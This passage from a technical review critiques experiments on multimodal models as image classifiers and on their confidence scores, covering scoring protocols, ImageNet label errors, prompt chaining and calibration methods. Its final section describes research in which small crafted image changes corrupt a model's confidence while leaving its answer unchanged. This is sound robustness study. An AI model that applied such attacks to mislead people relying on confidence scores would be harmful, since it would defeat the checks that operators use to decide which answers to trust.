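| Breast, a genetic marker | 60% | 90% | 2.0 | 24% |
| Breast, cancer subtype | 64% | 90% | 2.0 | 31% |
| Lung, site of the sample | 46% | 93% | 2.6 | 1% |
| Lung, site of the tumour | 44% | 92% | 2.5 | 3% |

All four tasks reached the 90% target on average, but the lung sets almost never narrowed the diagnosis to one class. The breast marker has only three classes, so a set of the average size, two classes, rules out only one.

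Hu and colleagues emphasise that when the top answer was wrong, the set still contained the true class in 73% to 87% of cases. This is much less impressive than it sounds. If every set includes the top answer, this share has to equal

$$\frac{\text{share of sets with the true class} - \text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

For the breast marker, this gives (0.902 − 0.596)/0.404, or 76%, which matches the published figure. The formula also reproduces the other three published figures. The share is highest for the lung tasks partly because the top answer was wrong more often there, so the size of the sets is a better measure of their usefulness.

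The images came from a commercial collection that was probably new to the pretrained models, so the study tests their features on unfamiliar data. The calibration and test cases both came from this collection, so the study does not test how well the prediction sets work on data from a different source. A hospital with different patients or scanners would need its own labelled cases before it could rely on the 90% coverage.

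## Experiments that use large multimodal models as image classifiers

The classifiers in the previous comparisons were mostly image encoders with a new output layer or contrastive models given a list of class names, neither of which writes text. A large multimodal model can do the same task without further training by answering in text, so testing its answers tests the language model as well as the encoder. However, the tester has to convert each reply into a class, and the choice of method can change the score more than switching models does.

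The multimodal models in these experiments came out between 2023 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 recognise objects. The effects of protocols and labels are more likely to apply to newer models, because they come partly from the tests themselves.

### One photograph under three protocols

Kisel and colleagues show a photograph that ImageNet labels "breakwater". Annotators who relabelled it for the study chose "albatross" and "mountain". GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

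If the question is open, "seagull" is an acceptable reply, and a text encoder would probably match it to "albatross".

If the prompt lists all 1,000 names and the model still answers "seagull", which is not one of them, strict scoring counts the answer as wrong regardless of the image's labels. Matching the answer to the nearest name would again give "albatross".

In a multiple-choice test, the options might be "breakwater", "espresso", "sunglasses" and "laptop". Kisel and colleagues exclude any name that the new annotators accepted from the wrong options, so "albatross" can't appear. A model that detects a seabird will probably still choose "breakwater", because the other three make no sense.

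| Protocol | Recorded class | By the original label | By the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | albatross | wrong | right |
| Full list, strict | none | wrong | wrong |
| Full list, nearest name | albatross | wrong | right |
| Four options | breakwater | right | wrong |

By the original label, "albatross" is wrong because it does not match "breakwater", although the picture does show one.

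### Scores under each protocol

Kisel and colleagues ran these protocols on 31,250 ImageNet pictures, 50 from each of 625 classes. The table gives each model's release year and its accuracy against the original labels. The last column gives the share of replies that were not among the 1,000 class names when the prompt listed them all.

| Model | Full list, strict | Full list, nearest name | Open question | Replies off the list |
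|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 75.40% | 76.40% | 70.92% | 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5 (2025) | 64.14% | 64.31% | 59.23% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | 63.86% | 66.74% | 68.74% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (2024) | 43.40% | 52.66% | 62.00% | 26.8% |

LLaVA-OneVision gains almost 19 points when the tester removes the list of class names, while InternVL3.5 loses about 5 and drops from second place to last. Counting every off-list reply as wrong penalises models that recognise the object but name it in their own words. More than a third of the off-list replies from GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision were fragments of a class name, such as "keyboard" for "computer keyboard". But most of LLaVA-OneVision's off-list replies had problems beyond wording, since matching them to the nearest class name made only about 40% of them correct on pictures with a valid class.

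The text encoder affects the score too. Qwen3-VL's open answers scored from 57.65% to 68.74%, depending on the encoder and on whether the tester put the class names into short sentences before encoding them. Kisel and colleagues report each model's score with its best encoder, which they chose by accuracy on the same pictures, so the open-question scores are probably slightly too high.

Models score much higher when the question is multiple choice. Kisel and colleagues tested this format on 625 pictures, one per class, first with random wrong options and then with classes that EVA-02, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, tends to confuse with the right one.

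| Model | Random wrong options | Confusable wrong options | Full list, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

Harder options reportedly lower scores by 10–15%, though the drops for individual models range from 9 points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision. With random options, the test can't distinguish the models.

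The test also counts some wrong answers as correct. The new annotators had rejected the original labels of 88 of the 625 pictures. GPT-4o disagreed with the original labels on only two or three pictures on average, so it must have chosen the rejected label for nearly all of the 88. Its score of 99.6% mostly reflects the ability to rule out absurd options.

### Errors in ImageNet's labels

For the new labels, trained annotators listed every ImageNet class they found in each picture. They found more than one class in 38% of the pictures and none in 4%. In almost 10%, they found at least one class but not the one in the original label. Kisel and colleagues left out most wild animals, which non-experts find hard to identify. They count an answer as correct if it matches any of the picture's new labels.

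| Model | Original labels | New labels | Right by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 68.74% | 76.68% | 65.87% |
| GPT-4o | 76.40% | 82.36% | 72.79% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.14% | 87.12% | 79.61% |
| EVA-02 | 90.13% | 90.04% | 84.37% |

The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrinks from 13.7 to 7.7 points. EVA-02's accuracy hardly changes because about 5.8% of its answers go from right to wrong and 5.7% go from wrong to right.

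EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels and seems to have learned some of their mistakes. On pictures with a single new label that matches the old one, EVA-02 is right 96% of the time and GPT-4o 86%. When the single new label contradicts the old one, EVA-02 is right 27% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. Part of a high ImageNet score therefore comes from matching ImageNet's labelling habits, which is of no use outside the benchmark.

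The new scores have their own bias, which makes weak models look slightly closer to strong ones. Kisel and colleagues count every reply as correct when a picture has no valid class. Compared with leaving those pictures out, this adds 0.4 points to EVA-02's score, 0.8 to GPT-4o's and 2.3 to that of PaliGemma 2, the weakest model they tested.

Some of the new labels also changed when annotators rechecked the 2,972 pictures where a new label had replaced the old one. This time they saw both sets of labels and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without their sources. GPT-4o's accuracy on these pictures rose from 34% to 55%, which would add about two points to its score on the whole set. Seeing its answers may have swayed the annotators, but the result suggests that a difference of a point or two between good models means little on this dataset.

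For a few of the excluded animals, Kisel and colleagues used an expert's labels for 159 pictures of the weasel family. GPT-4o got 134 right and EVA-02 got 128, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but their mistakes were quite different. GPT-4o recognised all 65 domestic ferrets but only 5 of the 28 polecats, while EVA-02 recognised 39 of the ferrets and 23 of the polecats. The two animals look very similar, and GPT-4o presumably called most of the polecats ferrets.

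Similarly, in the larger set, a class's difficulty for multimodal models correlates only weakly with its difficulty for ordinary classifiers. The classes an ImageNet classifier often gets wrong are therefore a poor guide to those a multimodal model will get wrong.

### Batches and answer formats

Testers often send several pictures in one request to save money. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, this made little difference to the accuracy of GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL, but LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% with one picture per request to 27.2% with ten.

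The order of the pictures matters even for the stronger models. When all ten pictures in a request came from the same class, GPT-4o's accuracy against the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%. The models tended to give every picture in the request the same label. A tester who works through a dataset folder by folder would get a higher score without noticing the inflation.

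Asking for a class number instead of a class name lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 74.2% to 70.2% and LLaVA-OneVision's from 42.6% to 7.7%. The 7.7% score can't be a measure of LLaVA-OneVision's vision, because the model scored 42.6% on the same images when asked for names.

In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) sent pictures in batches of 100. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 55.9% on ImageNet, against 77.2% for GPT-4o. But o4-mini did better with smaller batches, while two related models, o1 and o3, did better with larger ones, so no single batch size is fair to all of these models. A batch of one is the relevant test for someone who uploads one photograph at a time.

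### Open answers without a class list

A model's free-form answer can be correct without matching the label. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models "What type of object is in this image?" on ten datasets and scored the replies in four ways. Text inclusion checks whether the label appears word for word in the reply, so "couch" fails if the label is "sofa". The second score comes from Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model that judges whether the reply fits the label. The other two scores compare vectors representing the reply and the label. Semantic similarity uses the whole reply, while concept similarity uses parts of it so that extra words affect the score less.

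The table shows three of these scores on the hardest datasets, where the labels are particular models of car and aircraft.

| Model | Label appears in reply | Judge accepts reply | Concept similarity (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0% | 76.7% | 32.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.8% | 63.0% | 43.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9% | 60.7% | 62.3 |
| InternVL2 8B | 2.3% | 32.5% | 49.4 |

The judge gives the highest score to the model whose replies are least similar to the labels. Generic replies such as "car" would explain this, since they are true of every picture in the car dataset. A model can therefore raise its score from this judge by giving less specific replies.

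The comparison with contrastive models also depends on how answers are scored. On everyday objects and places, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 46.4% by text inclusion and 78.7% by the judge, while CLIP scored 76.4% when choosing from the class list. Qwen2-VL was therefore either 30 points behind CLIP or slightly ahead. Neither comparison is quite fair, because CLIP had the class list and the judge was lenient with Qwen2-VL's answers.

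Conti and colleagues found that rewording the question could make answers more precise. Asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of asking about an object, and doing the same for cars, food and other subjects, turned an average of 12.5% of generic replies into specific ones. Adding "Be specific." made the results worse. The models' answers apparently improved because the question named the subject, which a user with a particular task in mind would often do anyway.

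Some wrong answers named something else in the picture. Conti and colleagues ran an automatic tagger on the images and found that, depending on the model, between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers closely matched one of the tags. These shares are rough because the tagger also makes mistakes, but they are consistent with the fact that many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

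A prompt can also include a few labeled pictures, which the model can use without any change to its weights. Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, argue that the usual comparison with CLIP overlooks this ability. Without examples, the multimodal models they tested did worse than contrastive models at choosing a class from a fixed list.

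Good examples are harder to supply without a class list, and Garosi and colleagues report that the models struggled with imperfect ones. Their method, CIRCLE, gives the example pictures provisional labels, then repeatedly revises each label using the other examples as context. They report that it outperformed contrastive models on open-world classification. However, a consistent error could survive the revisions. If a model calls nearly every polecat a ferret, its provisional labels will tend to reinforce that mistake.

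A model can score well when given examples without having learned from them. *What Makes Multimodal In Context Learning Work* (Baldassini, 2024) found that when the tester chose examples similar to the test case, the models of the time did no better than a majority vote over the examples' answers. If the five most similar pictures are three ferrets and two polecats, the vote gives "ferret" without the multimodal model seeing the new picture. The models also tended to copy the answer of the last example. A test with examples should therefore report the majority vote as a baseline and vary the order of the examples.

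*On the Out Of Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, 2025) reports that giving a model examples can help it with unfamiliar data, but the benefit is less reliable when the examples differ from the test pictures in style, in how common each class is, or in misleading cues such as a typical background. A hospital that took its examples from another hospital's scans could have all three problems at once.

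### Corrupted pictures

Ramachandran and colleagues tested the same models on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on versions with corruptions such as blur and noise. OpenCLIP is an open contrastive model. The multimodal models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Ordinary | Corrupted | Drop in points | Relative drop | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H | 84.37% | 66.96% | 17.4 | 21% | 2.1 |
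| GPT-4o | 77.20% | 62.46% | 14.7 | 19% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.78% | 55.67% | 19.1 | 26% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.85% | 40.76% | 22.1 | 35% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 49.15% | 34.45% | 14.7 | 30% | 1.3 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 lose the same number of points, but Llama loses a much larger share of its correct answers. Llama still looks best in the last column because it made so many errors on ordinary pictures that the number could not increase by a large factor. Effective robustness would adjust for the different starting points, but calculating it requires fitting a line to many comparable models.

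The relative drops in accuracy for GPT-4o (19%) and OpenCLIP (21%) are too close to call either model more robust. OpenCLIP still classifies more of the corrupted images correctly, which is what matters to someone choosing between the two for this task.

### Detection, segmentation and depth as chains of questions

Classification is only a small part of vision. Ramachandran and colleagues extended the approach to other standard tasks by breaking each one into questions that a model can answer in words, a method they call prompt chaining.

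For object detection, where the goal is a tight box around each object, the model first lists the objects in the picture. The program then divides the picture into a grid of nine cells and asks the model whether each cell contains part of a given object. It discards the empty cells and repeats the process on what remains. Errors can build up quickly. If the model is right about each cell 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all nine cells right 83% of the time, and all 27 cells in three rounds 58% of the time.

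For segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, the program cuts the picture into small patches of similar colour and texture, and the model names the class of each patch. For depth, the model compares pairs of patches and says which is farther away. The program then finds a depth value $x_i$ for each patch by minimising

$$\sum_{(i,j)} (x_i - x_j - 1)^2$$

over all pairs in which the model judged patch $i$ to be farther than patch $j$, together with a term that keeps neighbouring patches similar. Leaving that term aside, suppose the model says that a wall is farther than a table, the table farther than a cup, and the wall farther than the cup. The solution puts the three in the right order, two thirds of a unit apart. If the model gets the last comparison wrong, the three answers contradict one another and the solution gives all three the same depth. With many comparisons, correct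 answers can outweigh a few such errors.

The chain, rather than the model, could cause a low score, so Ramachandran and colleagues added three controls. They put a specialist vision model through the same chain, calculated the score that perfect answers at every step would produce, and gave GPT-4o a blank image.

| | Detection, 50% overlap | Detection, 75% overlap | Segmentation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
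| Specialist alone | 91.3 | 86.2 | 65.5 | 0.95 |
| Specialist in the chain | 90.1 | 52.8 | 60.6 | 0.81 |
| Perfect answers in the chain | 92.2 | 49.3 | 83.4 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o in the chain | 60.6 | 32.0 | 44.9 | 0.54 |
| Blank image | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The detection scores are average precision, which combines how many objects the model finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least the stated amount. The segmentation score is the average overlap with the true regions, and the depth score is a rank correlation.

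The controls change the conclusion about precise boxes, because the chain accounts for 33 of the 54 points by which GPT-4o trails the specialist at 75% overlap. At 50% overlap, the chain accounts for only about 1 of the 31 points. The score with perfect answers is not a strict upper limit, since the specialist scores higher at 75% overlap.

Another control combines GPT-4o's own list of objects with perfect answers about the grid cells, to separate errors in naming objects from errors in locating them. The detection score at 50% overlap is then 75.4, so GPT-4o loses about 17 points through errors in the list and another 15 through errors in locating the objects.

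The comparison with a blank image matters most for depth. GPT-4o tended to guess that higher parts of a picture were farther away, which is often true indoors, and this guess alone gave a correlation of 0.25. GPT-4o's actual score of 0.54 is about halfway between that and the score perfect answers would get.

GPT-4o did much worse at judging which way surfaces face. On the left-right axis, its answers correlated at −0.14 with the truth, so they leaned slightly the wrong way. On the up-down axis, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.65 across five prompts, so a test with only one prompt could have been very misleading.

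Reasoning models seemed better at such tasks. On the left-right axis, o3 scored 0.48 and GPT-4o scored −0.30, but this comparison used only ten pictures, which Ramachandran and colleagues had chosen because GPT-4o did worst on them. That choice favours any other model. The comparison with o4-mini is better evidence because it used the full set of 100 pictures, on which o4-mini scored 0.22 and GPT-4o scored −0.14.

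### Confidence and ordinary use

These experiments measure recognition fairly well once the tester has checked the protocol and the labels. They reveal little about whether a model's confidence can be trusted. In their list prompts, Kisel and colleagues even told the model not to include "explanations, confidence scores, or extra text".

For someone who checks only some of a model's answers, the model's usefulness depends on both its accuracy and how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. By the new labels, GPT-4o was wrong on about 18% of the pictures. Checking the least confident fifth of its answers would catch every error if the ranking were perfect, but would still leave about 14% of all answers wrong if the ranking were no better than chance.

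Converting replies to classes can also erase expressions of doubt. About 6% of GPT-4o's off-list replies, or roughly 100 of its 31,250 answers, were statements such as "I don't know". Strict scoring counts these as wrong, and the nearest-name step replaces each with a class the model never proposed. An off-list reply may also be a weak sign that a picture is difficult. GPT-4o gave one for 16% of the pictures with no valid class, compared with 4% of those with exactly one.

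Prompt chains raise a different problem, because they measure what a model can do with a program's help. When Ramachandran and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for the coordinates of each box, its detection score at 50% overlap was 17.7, compared with 60.6 with the chain. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55.1 when asked directly and 39.8 with the chain. GPT-4o therefore looks better than Gemini at finding objects with the chain, but far worse without it. The direct result is more relevant to a person who simply asks where something is.

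Open-ended work also involves many claims. If a description names ten objects and each name has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole list is right only about 60% of the time. The description may also give counts, positions and causes, or mention things that are not in the image. A test that asks for one class name checks none of this. GPT-4o's result on polecats is therefore a good reason to distrust what that version writes about a polecat, but its result on ferrets is much weaker evidence that a paragraph about a ferret will be correct.

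## Experiments on the confidence attached to generated answers

A large multimodal model has no single probability for a written answer, so testers have to construct a confidence score. Two reasonable methods can give very different scores for the same answer.

### Why a written answer has no single probability

Suppose a photograph shows a bus, a lamp post hides part of its route number, and a user asks which route it is. The model might reply "38" (with probability 0.40), "It's the 38" (0.20), "33" (0.25) or "The bus is on route 33" (0.15). The most likely wording has a probability of 0.40, but the two replies that mean 38 have a combined probability of 0.60. A real model has far too many possible wordings to list them all and add up their probabilities.

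Reasoning adds a second difficulty. Many models write out some reasoning $r$ before the answer $a$, and the answer then depends on what they wrote. For an image $x$ and a question $q$:

$$P(a \mid x, q) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, q)\,P(a \mid r, x, q)$$

Suppose the model describes the hidden digit as an 8 in 60% of runs and as a 3 in the other 40%. After writing "8" it answers 38 with probability 0.98, and after writing "3" it answers 38 with probability 0.03. Its overall chance of answering 38 is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03, or 0.60. A tester who looks only at the final tokens of a run where the model wrote "8" sees 0.98, because the uncertain choice between 8 and 3 came earlier in the run.

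Even the 0.60 is only the chance that the model will write 38, not the chance that 38 is right.

### Three sources of confidence

Token probabilities are the source of confidence scores that takes the least computation. The tester multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the model's reply. If the reply is "38" and the tokens "3" and "8" each have a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.98. If the model instead writes "It's the 38" and "It's" has a probability of 0.30, the score is below 0.30, although the claim is the same. Testers often avoid this problem by offering lettered options and reading only the probabilities of the letters. If A (38) has 0.72, B (33) has 0.18 and other tokens have the remaining 0.10, the confidence in A is 0.72 divided by the two options' total of 0.90, or 0.80.

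A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, as in "38, 90% sure". This works with any model that accepts a prompt, even if the developer does not release token probabilities. But the model generates "90%" in the same way as any other text, so the figure may not match the token probabilities.

The last source is agreement among repeated samples. The tester asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the replies by meaning. If six replies mean 38 and four mean 33, the agreement is 60%. Semantic entropy summarises the groups in one number. With a share $p_g$ of the replies in group $g$:

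$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

Here $H$ is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups, and it would be 0 if all ten replies agreed. A tester can rank answers by $H$, but has to convert it to a probability before computing ECE. Sampling ten replies also takes ten times as much compute as generating one, and another model is usually needed to group the replies by meaning.

The answer "38" therefore has a confidence of 98%, 90% or 60%, depending on the source. Agreement gives the most sensible number in this example, but it would fail if the model misread the digit in the same way every time.

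### Before and after training on pictures

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of these models, used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions to test whether learning to handle pictures damages calibration. The models it tested are now of historical interest only. One of them, LLaVA-1.5, learns in two stages. The first trains only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, and the second also trains the language model on instructions about pictures. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results on MMBench before and after the second stage, and Qwen-VL's before and after similar fine-tuning.

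| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, before | 54% | 45% | 0.118 |
| LLaVA 7B, after | 74% | 76% | 0.075 |
| LLaVA 13B, before | 64% | 42% | 0.235 |
| LLaVA 13B, after | 74% | 84% | 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL, before | 74% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Qwen-VL, after | 76% | 76% | 0.079 |

ECE fell here but rose for both LLaVA models on SEED-Bench, another broad test, so Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has no consistent effect on calibration. This holds for ECE, but fine-tuning did change the direction of the error. On MMBench, SEED-Bench and two smaller datasets, average confidence was below accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and dataset before fine-tuning, and above it in 10 of the 12 afterwards. Some of the initial underconfidence may have arisen only because the models had not yet learned the answer format well.

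Chen and colleagues also gave text-only questions to four language models and to the multimodal models built from them. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ECE changed by between −0.04 and +0.06 from the language model to the multimodal one. All eight models were overconfident. The 13B LLaVA was right 43% of the time with an average confidence of 74%, and the language model it was built from was right 41% of the time with an average confidence of 67%. Most of the overconfidence on text was therefore present before the model was trained on images.

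### Token probabilities compared with stated percentages

In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these sources on the same answers. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, took the normalised probabilities of the option labels, and had each model state a percentage for every option. The table shows some of the results. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU.

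| Model and benchmark | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, MMBench | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| InternVL3.5 8B, MMBench | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| InternVL3.5 8B, MMMU-Pro | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The confidence percentages GPT-4o stated were slightly better calibrated than its token probabilities but much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Token probabilities ranked answers better for all seven models on MMBench, MMStar and ConBench. On MMMU-Pro, however, stated percentages ranked answers better for at least four of the open models.

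Some of these figures probably reflect the scoring more than the models. Dang and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL as severely overconfident on MMBench, but their raw and accuracy-adjusted ranking scores together imply that it was right about 88% of the time. A model with that accuracy can't be overconfident by 0.38 on average, because its average confidence would have to exceed 100%. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 50%, which is the value they assign when a reply gives no percentage. Many of Qwen2.5-VL's replies may therefore have contained no percentage.

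The same calculation gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 21% on AI2D, a set of diagram questions, where the much smaller MiniCPM-V-2.6 gets 79%. GPT-4o's token ECE of 0.55 on that benchmark looks like the result of misread option labels. The implied accuracies on MMMU-Pro are also odd, with 54% for InternVL2.5 4B and 29% for the newer and larger InternVL3.5 8B, so the reversal there needs confirmation.

Dang and colleagues then combined the two sources using a logistic regression with non-negative weights. Its five features include both confidences and how closely they agree. A final step shifts every score so that average confidence equals accuracy. Testers need labelled answers for this step and have to repeat it when they move to harder questions.

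The combination lowered ECE on most benchmarks but often did little to improve how well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. For InternVL3.5 on MMMU-Pro, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.02, but AUROC also fell, from 0.70 with the stated percentages to 0.60 with the combination. The stated percentages would therefore be better for choosing which answers to check.

### Confidence in seeing and confidence in reasoning

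A wrong answer about the bus could come from misreading the digit, or from reading it correctly and then looking up the wrong route. A single percentage doesn't separate these. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state two confidences. The model describes the picture and gives a visual confidence $c_v$, then reasons and gives a reasoning confidence $c_r$, and finally answers. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean:

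$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v + c_r}$$

If confidence is 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning, $\Phi$ is 0.45, lower than the ordinary average of 0.60. $\Phi$ is not the probability that both steps are right. If each step had an independent 80% chance of being right, both would be right 64% of the time, but $\Phi$ would be 0.80. Training can correct for this difference because it compares $\Phi$ with whether the answer was right.

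The training builds on RLCR, an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers and subtracts the squared error of the confidence, as in the Brier score. Visual confidence needs a separate target, but no labels show whether a description is accurate, so Xiao and colleagues compute a substitute. They hide 80% of the picture and measure how much the token probabilities of the description change. The substitute is higher when the probabilities change more, which suggests that the description depends on the picture, and when the model is more certain of each token. On 1,500 descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro had judged for accuracy, the substitute separated the accurate ones from the rest with an AUROC of 0.75, so the training target is wrong fairly often.

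The table shows averages over 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and visual reasoning, for Qwen3-VL 4B.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.69 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.164 | 0.68 |
| With the visual target | 71.5% | 0.121 | 0.75 |
| With heavier penalties for poorly grounded tokens | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.76 |

Asking for two numbers made no difference by itself. The gain came from training the visual confidence against something that depends on the picture.

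The comparison with RLCR is safer evidence than the comparison with the untrained model, which Xiao and colleagues emphasize more. They report an average ECE of 0.421 for the untrained model, but some of the figures behind that average look wrong. On a set of geometry problems, the untrained model has an accuracy of 51%, an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.77. The AUROC suggests that the model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right. If so, accuracy is about 51% in every confidence bin, and the ECE can't be higher than about 0.51.

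The trained model's ECE also varied widely around its average. It was 0.017 on A-OKVQA, which asks common-sense questions about photographs, and 0.335 on MMMU-Pro, where RLCR and the other methods did no better than 0.340. The model was trained mainly on visual reasoning problems, so it seems to have learned how often it is right on those more than how to judge its knowledge of the college subjects in MMMU-Pro.

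### Taking the picture away

If a model's confidence depends on the image, it should fall when the image is removed. Xiao and colleagues tested this on DynaMath, a set of math problems with diagrams, by removing the images and keeping the questions.

| Model | Average confidence with the picture | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untrained | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| RLCR | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.83 | 0.22 |

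The untrained model was right 49% of the time with the diagrams, so its confidence without them was higher than even its accuracy with them. The result for VL-Calibration is encouraging but unsurprising, since its training had already compared full pictures with mostly hidden ones. A missing picture is also easy to detect, so a model could lower its confidence when the picture is missing and still be too confident when a picture is present but doesn't influence the answer.

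Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, address that harder case. They leave the model unchanged and train a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the model's internal vector whether the answer will be right. The probe reads the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. During training, each question appears once with the real picture and once with a black one. For every question that the model answered correctly, the probe's loss includes

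$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{blank}})\bigr)$$

where the two $p$ values are the probe's confidences and $\gamma$ is a minimum gap. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the confidences are 0.8 and 0.7, the loss is 0.1. If the confidence with the black picture is 0.5, the loss is zero. In use, the probe needs only the real picture.

The probe was trained on 20,000 questions from GQA, a dataset about everyday photographs, and tested on 30,514 questions from GQA and six other datasets, which include medical images and financial charts. The table averages the results over five open models from 2024 and 2025.

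| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Percentage stated in a second query | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained without black pictures | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Probe trained with black pictures | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The largest difference is between asking the model for its confidence and training a probe. The comparison gives the probes an unfair advantage on ECE, because they learned from 20,000 labelled answers and the model's stated percentages were not corrected with the same labels. Correcting the percentages would improve their AUROC of 0.66 much less than their ECE.

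The black pictures add about 2 points of AUROC in this comparison. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found a drop of 3.3 points in a separate test that removed only this part of the loss. The effect is consistent but modest. Another kind of probe had lower ECE on two of the five models. On answers that stayed the same whatever the picture showed, the new probe had a significantly better Brier score in 31 of 35 comparisons with other methods, which supports the idea that it detects guessing.

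However, an answer that depends little on the picture can still be right. In most cases, a model can correctly answer "what colour is the banana?" from the text alone. Confidence should match the chance of being right, and dependence on the picture is useful only as a clue to that chance. The evidence also comes mainly from short answers, as only 60 of the test questions called for open-ended replies. The method needs access to internal vectors, so it cannot be used on models available only through a developer's interface.

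### Changing the confidence but not the answer

In August 2026, the same lead researchers published a more fundamental objection in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026). They argue that if confidence belonged to the answer, identical answers to the same question should have the same confidence. They show that very small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can greatly change the confidence without changing any token of the answer. They conclude that confidence is a separate signal produced by the same network, and that someone can corrupt it separately.

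Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested seven measures of confidence, mostly token probabilities and probes on internal vectors, on four open models and three question datasets. Each dataset had 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model. On the original pictures, the median AUROC across the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83. On pictures altered to do the most harm, it was 0.09 or less in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than right ones. When they also required the probabilities of all possible next tokens to stay close to the originals, 62% of the effect remained.

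The worst case assumes that the attacker knows which answers are right. Even when the attacker did not know this, AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures that could be tested fairly. A separate checking model resisted the attack only when the attacker had no access to it.

A careful tester should already accept the title's claim. Two "yes" answers deserve different confidences if their questions differ in difficulty, or if one is about a sharp picture and the other about a badly blurred one. A score that depended only on the words of the answer would be a poor measure. The damaging result is that changes with no bearing on whether the answer is right can reverse the ranking.

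The paper measures ranking, not calibration, but such a reversal would ruin both. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them right. It assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 0.2 to the other 50, of which 10 are right. ECE is 0 and AUROC is 0.80. If an attacker moves every right answer to 0.2 and every wrong one to 0.8, ECE rises to 0.8 and AUROC falls to 0. Accuracy and average confidence both stay at 50%, so an operator who watched only those two numbers would see no change.

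These attacks do not invalidate calibration figures measured on ordinary pictures, because an attacker supplies a different population of inputs. Random blur is very unlikely to produce the changes that a deliberate search finds. The finding matters most when the person supplying the picture gains from a wrong decision, as with photographs of damage in an insurance claim, and much less when someone photographs the contents of their own fridge. The main attacks require full access to the model. The headline results also leave out confidence that is stated as a percentage or estimated from repeated samples, so they do not show that every kind of confidence is equally easy to corrupt.

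### Findings about classifiers that carry over

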